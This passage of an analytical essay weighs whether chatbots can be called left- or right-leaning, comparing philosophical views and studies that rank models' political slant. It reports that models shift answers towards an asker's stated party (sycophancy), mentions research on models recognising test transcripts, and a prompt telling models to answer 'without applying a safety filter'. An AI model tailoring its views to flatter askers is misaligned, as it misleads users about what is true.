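Here θ is the person's position on the left–right line, and β measures how strongly that position affects opinion on the issue. The second part, ν, is a stable opinion that the person's other answers don't predict, such as a conservative's lasting support for legal marijuana. The third, ε, changes from one interview to the next. The researchers scaled θ to have a variance of 1, so ideology's share of the variation is β² divided by the sum of β² and the variances of ν and ε.

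On average, ideology accounted for 14 per cent of the variation, stable individual opinions for 42 per cent and instability for 45 per cent (the figures are rounded). These shares fit the correlations that Broockman found. A person's two answers to the same question share both ideology and stable individual opinions, which together make up 56 per cent of the variation, and the correlation between such answers was 0.56. Answers to different questions share only ideology, and their correlation was 0.13.

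A single left-right line describes politicians much better than it describes citizens. In a comparison based on single interviews, ideology accounted for 55 per cent of the variation among state legislators and 15 per cent among citizens. Suppose an issue divides each group evenly, and an observer knows only whether someone is left or right of the middle. Under the statistical model's assumptions, the observer would correctly guess a legislator's side on the issue about 77 times in 100 and a citizen's about 63 times, compared with 50 by chance.

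Adding a second dimension raised ideology's share among citizens from 14 to 24 per cent, so two labels would still leave out most of what people think. The exact figures depend on the issues and the wording of the options. The researchers also couldn't distinguish unstable answers from real changes of mind between the two interviews. But *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* reports that unusual combinations of opinions are also widespread in Britain, so the general finding isn't confined to one American survey.

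The precedent therefore supports the instrumentalist only if models resemble legislators more than voters. Researchers could test this by asking many models the same questions several times and dividing up the variation in the same way. They would need to vary the wording, because a model given identical wording at temperature zero will hardly ever contradict itself, which would make its answers look more stable than they are.

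Broockman accepts some uses of a score even for voters. A score can show that one group supports liberal policies more often than another, when it doesn't matter which policies those are. By the same reasoning, a developer could use a score to report that a new version of a model gives fewer left-wing answers than the last one. A user could not predict from that score alone what the new version will say about rent control.

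### The case for dropping the label

Eliminativists have a more basic objection, which would apply even if the scores predicted well. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising actor, using the game of 20 questions as an illustration. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may not have chosen one and only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the other player gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

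They argue that a model likewise never commits to one character. At each point in a conversation, many characters fit what it has written so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. They conclude that a model has no authentic voice behind these characters and that "it is role-play all the way down". In their view, the network that produces the characters has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own.

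Shanahan and colleagues apply the idea of role play to deception and self-awareness, so extending it to ideology is an inference, though a natural one. A chatbot that argues for rent control may be playing a helpful assistant, and writers of its training text may have given such characters left-wing opinions. The opinions would then belong to the character rather than the model. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, every model with at least 70 billion parameters moved towards the libertarian left when researchers gave it a left-libertarian persona. Three of the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters moved to the right on economics instead, so the ability to play a political role seems to depend partly on size.

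A model that can play many roles may still have a usual one. Researchers can check by adapting the game of 20 questions. They would generate the model's reply to a question about rent control 50 times, at an ordinary temperature and without assigning it a role. If it supports rent control in 25 replies and opposes it in 25, it resembles the player who never chose an object. If it supports rent control in 48, users can expect it to do so again, whether or not they call that a role. The consistency that Aldahoul and colleagues found at temperature zero doesn't settle this, because a model at that setting would probably name the same object every time too.

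Shanahan and colleagues think people can use words like "believes" to describe the character, as long as they remember that the network is playing it. This makes them eliminativists about the network's beliefs but closer to instrumentalists about the character's. Someone who says that ChatGPT leans left may mean only that the assistant character it usually plays gives left-wing answers, and the role-play argument doesn't show that to be false.

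Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, is milder still. He explains that he meant only to say when a word is appropriate, not what models really are. It is natural to say that ChatGPT "thinks" someone wrote a certain paper, and easier than describing its weights. But the word "belief" best suits creatures that find things out and change what they do, for example by going to see whether a pot is full of water, which a chatbot that only exchanges text can't do. Shanahan thinks people need less caution with systems that can see, search the web or control a robot. If his advice extends to politics, it supports using political labels carefully, and more freely as models become able to do more.

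Fenoglio (2026) gives a reason why greater ability wouldn't help. In *Asymmetric Communication*, he argues that people project on to models properties that exist only in human communication, and he discusses intelligence, hallucination, agency, sentience and alignment. Ideology isn't on his list, but the argument might extend to it. If a politician promises to oppose tax rises and then votes for one, voters can demand an explanation and vote her out. If a chatbot opposes a tax in the morning and supports it in the afternoon, they can complain to the company, but the chatbot has no promise to keep and no office to lose, so it has no ideology if having one requires commitments of this kind.

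By Fenoglio's argument, the perceptions that make a label true on the response-dependent view would be projections. Freire and colleagues similarly write of "linguistic pareidolia", comparing it to seeing faces in clouds, though they add that not every psychological description of a machine has to be wrong.

Fenoglio's argument is a good reason not to call a model "a socialist", a term that suggests someone who has taken up a cause and can betray it. It is a weaker reason to avoid "left-leaning", because observers still need a word for the difference when two models answer the same question about taxes differently. Fenoglio also holds that no behaviour could show that a model has commitments, because commitment depends on the model's standing among people. Observers therefore can't use his argument to decide which models to describe as left-leaning and which as neutral.

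### Whether a label can work with no ideology behind it

Trait realists object to instrumentalism too, arguing that if a label keeps predicting new answers, something must make those answers go together, because a long run of lucky guesses is very unlikely. An instrumentalist can agree that the label's success needs an explanation but deny that the explanation has to be an ideology. For example, "the sun goes down at eight" correctly predicts when the sun will disappear from view, but it works because the Earth rotates, not because the sun moves down.

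Broockman notes that race, income, education and marriage rates are correlated across American neighbourhoods, so a standard statistical analysis finds one large dimension common to them. A score on that dimension would help predict a neighbourhood's income from its marriage rate, but nobody would conclude that race and marital status are the same thing. Likewise, a model's answers on taxes and guns could be correlated because the people who wrote its training text held those opinions together, or because annotators rewarded both.

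An instrumentalist still has good reason to ask why a model's answers go together, because the explanation shows when the label will stop predicting them. If the answers go together only because of the training text, a developer who retrains the model on immigration may change only its answers on that topic. An observer who knew only that "left-leaning" had predicted the model's answers would keep using it for immigration and start guessing wrong. If one internal variable caused all the answers, the retraining might shift many of them together.

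### What people wrongly infer from the label

People who learn that a colleague is left-wing reasonably expect her to want a left-wing party to win. But Broockman points out that even in people, party loyalty is distinct from having consistent opinions, extreme opinions or strong feelings about an issue. The inference is weaker still for a model, which has no vote and may have learned how to answer policy questions separately from how to describe parties. It could argue for higher taxes in every conversation and still describe both parties' candidates fairly.

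Labels also lead people to infer motives. In the imaginary word-filter case, users might say that the chatbot was protecting its own side. If the company believed them, it might spend months retraining the model, and the refusals would continue until somebody edited the filter. Shanahan and colleagues similarly warn that when users trick a chatbot into making threats, they show that the model can produce a nasty character but don't reveal "an entity with its own agenda". In the same way, a user who coaxed a chatbot into a partisan rant would not have discovered its hidden political views.

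A chatbot's answers about tax are poor evidence of how it treats conservatives, though a conservative who hears it called left-wing may also expect it to be hostile to him. Researchers would have to test its treatment of users directly, for instance by having conservatives and liberals ask for help with the same letter and comparing the results. A model could treat one group worse whatever political positions it expressed.

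These mistakes can be harmful. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings made people harder to persuade, and a label that accurately described a model's opinions on abortion could likewise lead a reader to dismiss its sound answer about tax revenue.

### Whether a narrower phrase would do

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises researchers who use mental terms for findings that don't justify them. In one study, models judged, more accurately than chance, whether transcripts came from tests of a model. The researchers called this "evaluation awareness". Saying that the models can often recognise transcripts of tests would report the same result without mentioning awareness.

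"Argues for higher taxes when asked" is a plain description of a model's politics. Anyone can check it by asking, and it doesn't suggest loyalty, motive or hostility. It is enough for someone who uses a chatbot only for questions about tax. But it doesn't cover abortion or gun control. Few people would read a list of a hundred such descriptions, and the list still wouldn't cover every question.

How much a broader label such as "left-leaning" adds to a list of a model's positions depends on how strongly those positions correlate. If they correlate as weakly as those of American voters, the label adds little except false inferences, and the eliminativist has the better case. The label is more useful if the positions correlate as strongly as those of legislators, because it then saves a lot of reading and helps predict answers that nobody has yet collected. In that case, the instrumentalist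 can reasonably keep it and warn people about the inferences.

It would often be better to use a narrower label, as an interpretivist might, such as "usually gives left-wing answers on economic questions when asked in English". This wording applies "left-wing" to the answers instead of the model. Freire and colleagues note that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as a speaker, which may encourage people to imagine a mind behind the words. "ChatGPT is left-wing" encourages them to imagine a partisan much more than "its answers on tax are left-wing" does.

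## Whether readers' judgements and test scores agree

Nearly every test places the well-known chatbots left of centre, but their results differ on which models lean furthest and occasionally on which side a model is on. If "left-leaning" names one property, different ways of measuring it should rank the models in roughly the same order.

### Three ways to rank models

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey ranked models by the slant that members of the public perceived. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, readers judged at least one answer, from Amazon's Nova about the death penalty, to be fairly right-slanted.

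Questionnaires can be scored without readers judging the answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the 62 statements of the Political Compass as the baseline for an experiment on how answers change with the person asking. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes an autumn 2025 test of seven chatbots using the Political Compass and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into types from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

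Other researchers let the model write freely, then have a person or a program code the text by fixed rules. In a June 2026 test, The Washington Post asked six models more than two dozen political questions. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the models had 30 words for each answer, and a reporter coded the answers. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, put models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a workplace dispute over a union, in which the pressure to take a side grows over four stages. Three AI models then scored every reply on ten traits, five classed as liberal and five as conservative.

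Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined four methods in the hope that their weaknesses would offset each other. He compared the models' wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, used software to classify the models' policy recommendations, measured how favourably the models wrote about 290 public figures, and gave them three questionnaires. He then converted each result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a model's result and the group average, and combined the four scores.

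| Test and date | Method | Versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado, January 2025 | Four automated measures combined | Many, including Grok, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 1.1 2b | All left of centre; these three among the least biased |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, May 2025, reported by Harrison | Readers compare unnamed answers | 24, including o3 and gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25 | OpenAI furthest left, xAI second; Google and DeepSeek near neutral |
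| The same team, late summer 2025, in *AI's Political Architecture* | Readers judge answers | Five major models, including Grok and Gemini | Grok furthest left; only Gemini not noticeably left |
| Brookings, autumn 2025 | Two questionnaires | ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Llama, Gemini, Grok, Arya, Truth Search | Grok further right than before on one quiz, "establishment liberal" on the other; Arya very conservative; Gemini refused |
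| Khetan and Khetan, March 2026 | AI judges score role play | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Llama model, two versions of Qwen-3-235b | Seven on the left; Grok slightly right |
| Törnberg and Schimmel, May 2026 | Political Compass baseline | Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick | All left; Gemini and DeepSeek furthest |
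| Washington Post, June 2026, reported by Mediaite | A reporter codes 30-word answers | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Arya, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 most one-sided; Gemini usually gave both sides |

Few of these model versions appear in more than one row, so some of the disagreement may reflect changes in the models. Readers found DeepSeek's models near neutral in spring 2025. A year later, 70 per cent of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers to the Post gave only left-leaning arguments, but the newer model may lean further left than the older ones.

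### Google and DeepSeek

A change of version can't so easily explain why DeepSeek-R1 did badly on the questionnaire, because R1 was also among the models that the public had judged in 2025, as a later comparison in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows. In Törnberg and Schimmel's baseline, R1 tied with Gemini 2.5 Flash for furthest left, averaging −1.23 on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right).

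Coming first on this questionnaire means little, however. The five leftmost models were within 0.13 points of each other, with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring between −1.10 and −1.18. A model could move that far by answering "strongly agree" instead of "agree" on eight of the 62 statements. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the test with the same questions, Gemini's average moved by 0.08. Only Llama 4 Maverick, at −0.42, scored clearly differently from the rest.

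Readers saw far less slant in Google's answers than in OpenAI's, yet models from the two companies score almost the same on the Political Compass questionnaire. The most likely explanation is that the questionnaire has no neutral option. Suppose a model leans slightly left on 50 of the 62 statements. When it writes freely, it gives both sides almost equal space, and readers find it fair. On the questionnaire it has to pick a side, so 50 of its answers are left-wing.

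The Post's results for a newer Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fit this explanation. The model gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers and only the left's in the other 7 per cent. That 7 per cent is about two answers, too few to show a preference by themselves, but a model with a slight left-wing preference and a strong tendency to give both sides would produce similar results.

### Grok

Readers have twice put xAI's models at or near the left end, while Khetan and Khetan found Grok to be the only one of eight models on the right. Some of this disagreement may come from real changes in Grok. Brookings cites a New York Times comparison that found Grok's answers to more than half of a set of political questions moved right between the May and July 2025 versions. In July, Elon Musk objected to Grok's answer that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and a new version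 the next day named low fertility instead. But the readers who rated Grok furthest left judged models available in late summer, after these changes.

The evidence that Grok leans right is also weaker than it first appears. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), Khetan and Khetan give three different overall figures for Grok: −22.7, −17.84 and −7.81. They report that the last figure doesn't differ significantly from zero. Its standard deviation across the 20 scenarios is 30.83, nearly four times that of most other models.

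Their scoring also mixes politics with tone. It counts "moral certainty" as a conservative trait and "nuanced pragmatism" as a liberal one, so a speech for nationalising the banks would score as less left-wing if it sounded confident. Grok had the highest score for moral certainty, 17.87 out of 20, and Claude the lowest, 10.04. In the breakdown by trait, Claude's total is about 45 points to the left of Grok's, and these two traits account for about 14 of those points. Without them Grok would still score about −10, and in the role play it opposed a carbon tax and a $25 minimum wage, though Claude opposed the $25 minimum wage too.

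The same two traits explain an odd result in the judges' trial run. The judges gave a deliberately balanced text 15.5 points on the left side, and Khetan and Khetan conclude that AI judges don't treat neutrality as the centre. But the formula would give a text with full marks for nuance and none for certainty 18.75 points for those two traits alone. If a balanced text scores about 15, then Gemini, at 14.18 in the breakdown by trait, is close to neutral, as readers thought. However, another table in the paper puts Gemini at 28.43, which would make it clearly left-wing.

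Grok's bluntness could therefore push readers' judgements and test scores in opposite directions. Readers may notice a left-wing answer more when it makes no concessions, while the scoring formula counts the lack of concessions as conservative. The Post's figures, as Mediaite reports them, show how often Grok argued only one side. The last column is the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments minus the share with only right-leaning ones.

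| Model | Only left | Only right | Both | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 |
| Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 |

Grok took one side in 73 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 7 per cent, yet they tie in the last column and Mediaite calls them by far the most balanced. Grok's right-wing and left-wing answers cancel out only across the whole set. On trans rights, The Decoder says, Grok gave only the right-wing position, so a user who asks about that topic alone sees one side.

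### Forced choices and refusals

The chatbot Arya comes from Gab, a right-wing social network that advertises its "conservative principles". In Brookings' test, Arya got the most right-wing result available on the Pew quiz and was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on the Political Compass. But in the Post's test, half of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments and 3 per cent contained only right-leaning ones.

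Gab may have changed Arya in the months between, but the quiz results suggested that its conservatism was shallow. The researchers asked each question three times, and Arya's answer varied on 42.5 per cent of the questions. It also garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Perhaps Gab had trained it to pick conservative options without changing much of what it wrote when it had no options to choose from.

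Questionnaires can disagree with each other, too. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier test by Rozado, but the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Even one questionnaire can give a model different scores. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that the phrasing of the prompt can shift a model's position significantly. Further training can also shift it, but politically neutral text shifted the scores no differently from political text, whereas people, they point out, don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae.

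Incoherent answers can make a model look moderate. Rozado found that models that had only been pretrained leaned slightly left in their wording, policy recommendations and treatment of public figures, but scored nearer the centre on questionnaires. He suggests these models often answered them incoherently. If a model picks options almost at random, its left-wing and right-wing picks cancel out.

Refusals cause a similar problem. Suppose a model refuses three-quarters of the statements and gives the most left-wing answer to the rest. On a scale from −2 to 2, it averages −0.5 if the researcher counts refusals as zero, and −2 if the researcher leaves them out. In the Brookings test, the Gemini app refused every question despite repeated prompting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than Sonnet 4. Törnberg and Schimmel did get a score for Gemini 2.5 Flash, possibly because the app includes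 instructions that don't apply when researchers call the model directly. Most users have the app, so a score for the model without those instructions may not reflect the answers they see.

Combining several methods doesn't remove these problems, because opposite results can cancel out just as opposite answers do. Rozado says that other methods might have produced a markedly different ranking.

### The same models and the same questions

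To separate the effect of the method from changes in the models, researchers would have to use both readers and a questionnaire to assess the same model versions in the same month. Poole-Dayan and colleagues come closest to this. They compared the slant scores from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey with their own measure of how many of the public's viewpoints an answer represents, although both measures depend on readers.

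To find the viewpoints, the researchers had 1,208 Americans write down their opinions and vote on each other's, then grouped people who voted alike. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight models' answers represented their own perspective. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint rate the answer at least 4 on average. The answer's score is the share of viewpoints it covers. On gun control the researchers found six viewpoints, so an answer that covered two would score 0.33. Across 60 questions the models averaged 0.39.

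Seven models and 15 questions appeared in both studies. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. The researchers suggest that a model can seem neutral by giving a bland, middling answer that hardly anyone would recognise as their own opinion. This is plausible, but with only seven models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about a third of the time. It is safer to conclude only that a low slant score is weak evidence of how well a model represents people.

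The results also depended on the choice of questions. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on the 15 questions from the slant survey, which concern disputed issues in US politics. It came last on the other 45, written by people around the world about subjects such as work, religion and family, when the researchers weighted each viewpoint by the number of people who held it. The people, models and rating scale were the same for both sets of questions.

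Topic selection can also make a lean look stronger. Törnberg and Schimmel gave their six models 1,540 questions from Pew surveys, and the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 57 to 63 per cent of the questions. On the 293 questions that divide the parties most, the figure was 75 to 82 per cent. The slant survey and the Post's test both used contentious issues, so they probably found more slant than they would have with a random sample of political questions.

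Readers' expectations about companies are a less likely cause of the disagreement over Grok. The survey hid the models' names, so Grok's link to Musk could not have affected how readers rated it. Names could matter a great deal in everyday use, though. Truth Search, a chatbot on Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited a handful of conservative outlets in every answer, yet Brookings found that it scored left of centre on both quizzes. A user who noticed the name and the sources might well guess that it leans right.

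### Who does the coding

To record which side's arguments an answer contains, a reporter has to decide which arguments belong to each side. Világgazdaság mentions a question about Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that let companies and unions spend freely on independent campaigning. OpenAI's model answered in favour of revisiting the ruling, which most Americans would recognise as a left-wing position. Other questions are harder to code. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model could earn a left-wing mark for leaving out a bad argument. Gemini was the only model to give an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory, which was that it could strengthen the economy.

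Human coding is slow and expensive, so researchers often use AI models instead. Hall and his colleagues found that AI ratings of slant frequently differed from the public's. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which had models classify news articles by political position, helps to show how. The models often labelled neutral articles left-leaning, and they recognised 19.2 per cent of far-left articles but only 2.0 per cent of far-right ones. A ranking that relies on such models as coders may exaggerate how far left the ranked models are.

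Hall worries that a biased model can't detect its own bias. But AI coders don't simply measure everything from their own position. If they did, a left-leaning coder would probably find neutral text right-wing, and Sakhawat and colleagues found the opposite error. Models may still treat a left-wing position as normal. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families answered much the same way when told to be centrists as when given no role, although their answers to individual statements came out on the libertarian left.

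AI models also mispredict how people will react to a text. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had an AI model replace emotive words in opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel, with milder ones. They showed both versions to 179 Republicans and to simulated conservatives played by six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5. The simulated readers found the milder headlines more trustworthy, but the real readers didn't.

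In a second experiment the AI changed how the headlines framed the issue, and this did raise conservatives' trust. The simulated readers' trust usually changed in the right direction but sometimes by too much, and three of the six models predicted a backlash among liberals that didn't happen. All six also wrongly predicted that people with the strongest party identity would respond most. Trust in a headline is different from perceived slant in a chatbot's answer, but a company that tested its chatbot only on simulated readers might still conclude that swapping a few words had helped when the public had noticed no improvement.

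AI raters can do well when given more information about the person whose opinion they are predicting. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each participant's written opinion and that participant's ratings of other models' answers to the same question. The resulting ranking of models closely matched the human one, with a rank correlation of .88. An AI rater with this information can extend a human survey to new answers, but researchers still have to run the survey first.

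### Slant that readers don't notice

Human readers can miss political bias too. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used hidden instructions to make GPT-3.5 Turbo liberal, conservative or neutral, and confirmed these leanings with the Political Compass test. The neutral version refused to take a position on 76 per cent of the test's statements. Then 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, each talked to one version without knowing it might be biased.

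In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and revised it. Democrats who had talked to the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who had talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. The two versions used similar persuasion techniques, but the conservative one stressed themes such as citizens' safety, while the liberal one stressed themes such as a more equal society.

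Afterwards, 54 per cent of the people who had talked to a biased version said that it was probably or definitely biased. Two of the four possible answers meant yes, so random guessing would have given about 50 per cent. People who noticed the bias changed their opinions about as much as those who didn't. This finding is tentative, because the comparison had few participants and the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice the bias.

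Although the Political Compass placed the neutral version in the centre, that chatbot also moved members of both parties in the liberal direction on two little-known topics that liberals tend to support, multifamily housing and an old wildlife law. Fisher and colleagues suggest that this happened because people have no firm party line to follow on obscure issues.

Other experiments have produced different results on how often people notice a model's politics. Feroz and Kunst cite a 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which participants recognised the party identity a model was playing only 46 per cent of the time. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, most participants correctly perceived whether a chatbot was designed to be left-wing or right-wing. That study measured how far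 people thought the bot's politics were from their own. Fisher and colleagues instead asked whether the bot was biased, and the answers can differ because a conservative may recognise a chatbot as conservative and still think it fair.

### What each view predicts

A trait realist expects the rankings to agree once researchers test the same versions and allow for random error, because she thinks one inner variable causes all the answers. She can explain Gemini's results by saying that it has a left-wing preference but later training makes it give both sides in free text. This implies that Gemini's free answers would usually favour the left if users told it to stop giving both sides. She would have more trouble if the same version of Arya were right-wing on quizzes and left-wing in short answers, since one variable can't easily cause both.

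On the response-dependent view, a questionnaire score matters only as a prediction of what suitable readers would perceive, so if those readers and the questionnaire disagree about Gemini's slant, the questionnaire is wrong. Defenders of this view should expect readers to agree with one another more as conditions improve, for example when they see many answers side by side, but have no reason to expect their judgements to move towards the questionnaire scores. If careful readers' judgements consistently did move that way, it would suggest that the readers were detecting a lean that already existed. Defenders must also say whether the participants in Fisher and colleagues' study who noticed nothing were unsuitable readers, or whether the chatbot's answers to them had no slant.

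Interpretivists expect measures to agree when the tasks are alike and to differ when they aren't, because a model can show one pattern in free writing and another in forced choices. They can accept both results for Gemini by naming the task in each label. Grok's split between the Political Compass and the Pew quiz is harder for them to explain, because both are forced-choice questionnaires. They would have to look for a difference in topics, and if they found none, they should stop giving Grok a general label.

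An instrumentalist can accept that the rankings disagree. He predicts that reader surveys will best forecast which models people trust, and that coded answers will best forecast which arguments users see. An eliminativist predicts that the rankings will still disagree after researchers have matched model versions, questions and coders. If she is right, people would learn more from "Grok 4.3 took one side in 73 per cent of its short answers" than from any position on a left–right scale.

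## Whether an ideology label predicts what a model will do

An ideology label could be useful even though different tests rank the models differently. A conservative student who hears that a chatbot leans left wants to know how it will answer him when he raises a subject in his own words. But the label probably rests on a questionnaire that a researcher gave the model in English without saying who was asking. Researchers have tested how well such results hold under other conditions by rewording and translating the questions, telling the model who is asking, and having models vote on real laws.

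### Repeating the questionnaire

A model's answers to a questionnaire usually predict its answers when it takes an identical questionnaire again. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models the same 500 survey questions four times. The models most often chose the same option each time, although the temperature setting allowed their answers to vary randomly. Kamal and colleagues varied the temperature and two similar settings in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and found that these settings affected Political Compass scores far less than the phrasing of the prompt did.

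*Navigating the digital spectrum* tested each of eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on the Political Compass in 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other details. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10, which is rarely enough to turn a left-wing result into a right-wing one. Telling the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" had a larger effect. In English conversations, it moved every model towards the authoritarian end, by between 0.6 and 3.1 points.

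The same researchers warn against relying on a temperature of zero, at which a model always gives its most likely answer. A model that assigns nearly equal probability to two answers will then look consistent, but a slight rewording of the question may change its answer.

The researchers also measured how well the usual label, left-wing and libertarian, predicted individual answers. They took the expected direction from earlier studies instead of from these answers, so the test was fair. On economic statements, the most likely answers of the smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, leaned left 50 per cent of the time, as they would by chance. For the largest, with 27 billion, the figure was 71 per cent. The Qwen models ranged from 55 to 67 per cent, and the results for social statements were similar. For the larger models, the label predicts answers moderately well across 14 languages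 and many wordings. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre of the compass only because its answers barely depended on the statements.

A habit of agreeing doesn't explain the left-wing scores. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 Political Compass statements on which agreement is right-wing, 20 on which it is left-wing, and 6 that are not political. On their scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right), a model that chose "agree" every time would score (36 − 20) / 62, or about 0.26, slightly to the right.

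### When the asker is a conservative

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether a model's political lean stays the same when the asker changes. They used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass, a 25-question Pew quiz and 1,540 items in Pew's surveys of Americans, and the models gave 30,990 responses.

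The researchers first asked the questions without giving any information about the asker. They then kept both quizzes and the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans, and put a sentence before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

The researchers scored each of the model's survey answers by its distance from the answers that real Democrats and Republicans gave. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose", and the model picks the first. If 50 per cent of Democrats picked the first option, 30 per cent the second, 15 per cent the third and 5 per cent the fourth, the average Democrat is 0.75 steps from the model's answer. If the Republican shares were 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the average Republican is 2 steps away, so the answer counts as closer to Democrats. A mild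 left-wing answer can count the same as a strong one.

| Asker | Questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed the most. When the asker was conservative, their answers were closer to those of Republicans on about 85 per cent of the questions. The models were closer to Democrats slightly more often than that when the asker was progressive. On the Political Compass, five of the six models moved from the left of the scale to the right. The sixth, GPT-4o, also moved right, from −1.12 to −0.50, but stayed on the left of the scale.

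The label "left-leaning" would therefore have wrongly predicted most of these answers when the asker was a conservative. But the questions were the most partisan ones available, and few people tell a chatbot which party they support. In the CITP Blog's test of ChatGPT's memory, which is closer to ordinary use, the answers shifted towards the user's party by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Why the answers change

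Törnberg and Schimmel argue from their results that the models adapt to the person asking, and that the default score is itself partly an adaptation to an imagined asker who wants left-wing answers. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second.

A model could take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a description of the asker or as a request to answer the way a conservative Republican would. The researchers accept that some of the change in answers almost certainly comes from models taking it as a request. However, they also tried a sentence that described the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, which doesn't ask the model to play anyone. The answers still moved right, though less far. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models, so sycophancy is part of the explanation.

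By the researchers' distance measure, the conservative sentence moved the models eight times as far as the progressive one. They suggest that the progressive sentence had little effect because the models already assume by default that the asker wants a left-wing answer.

The ratio of eight is unstable because its denominator is close to zero. When the researchers averaged four runs, the progressive sentence had no measurable effect on the distance from Democrats. That distance is also a poor measure of movement to the left, because once a model's answer is as far left as the average Democrat's, moving further left increases the distance again.

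The progressive and conservative sentences, however, had similar effects on the shares in the table, relative to how far each could have moved them. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, the progressive sentence raised the share closer to Democrats from about 74 to 89 per cent, a little over half of the way to 100. The conservative sentence lowered it to about 29 per cent, roughly three-fifths of the way to zero.

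Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, found something similar when they gave seven models political personas. On scales from 0 to 100, a hardline free-market persona moved the models by 52 points on average and a revolutionary left-wing one by 38. Yet the left-wing persona brought them closer to its extreme, 8 points away compared with 11 for the free-market persona. Six of the seven models had started on the left, so they had further to move right. This asymmetry would appear whether the models lean left themselves or assume that the person asking does.

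Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the models had little room to move left, so they rely instead on a comparison between models. Models that leaned further left by default moved further right for a conservative (a correlation of .80). They argue that a model with a real commitment should have resisted moving.

With six models, though, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 6 per cent of the time. Both quantities also depend on the default answers, so if two models give a conservative the same answers, the one that started further left has moved further. And a model may score further left simply because it answers more decisively, whichever side it takes, and not because it is more committed.

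The researchers also asked each model what answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions, and then asked for its own. The models named the Democrat-favoured option 75 per cent of the time when the asker was not described, compared with 87 per cent for a progressive asker and 19 per cent for a conservative one. When the researchers asked who was probably asking, 94 per cent of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic.

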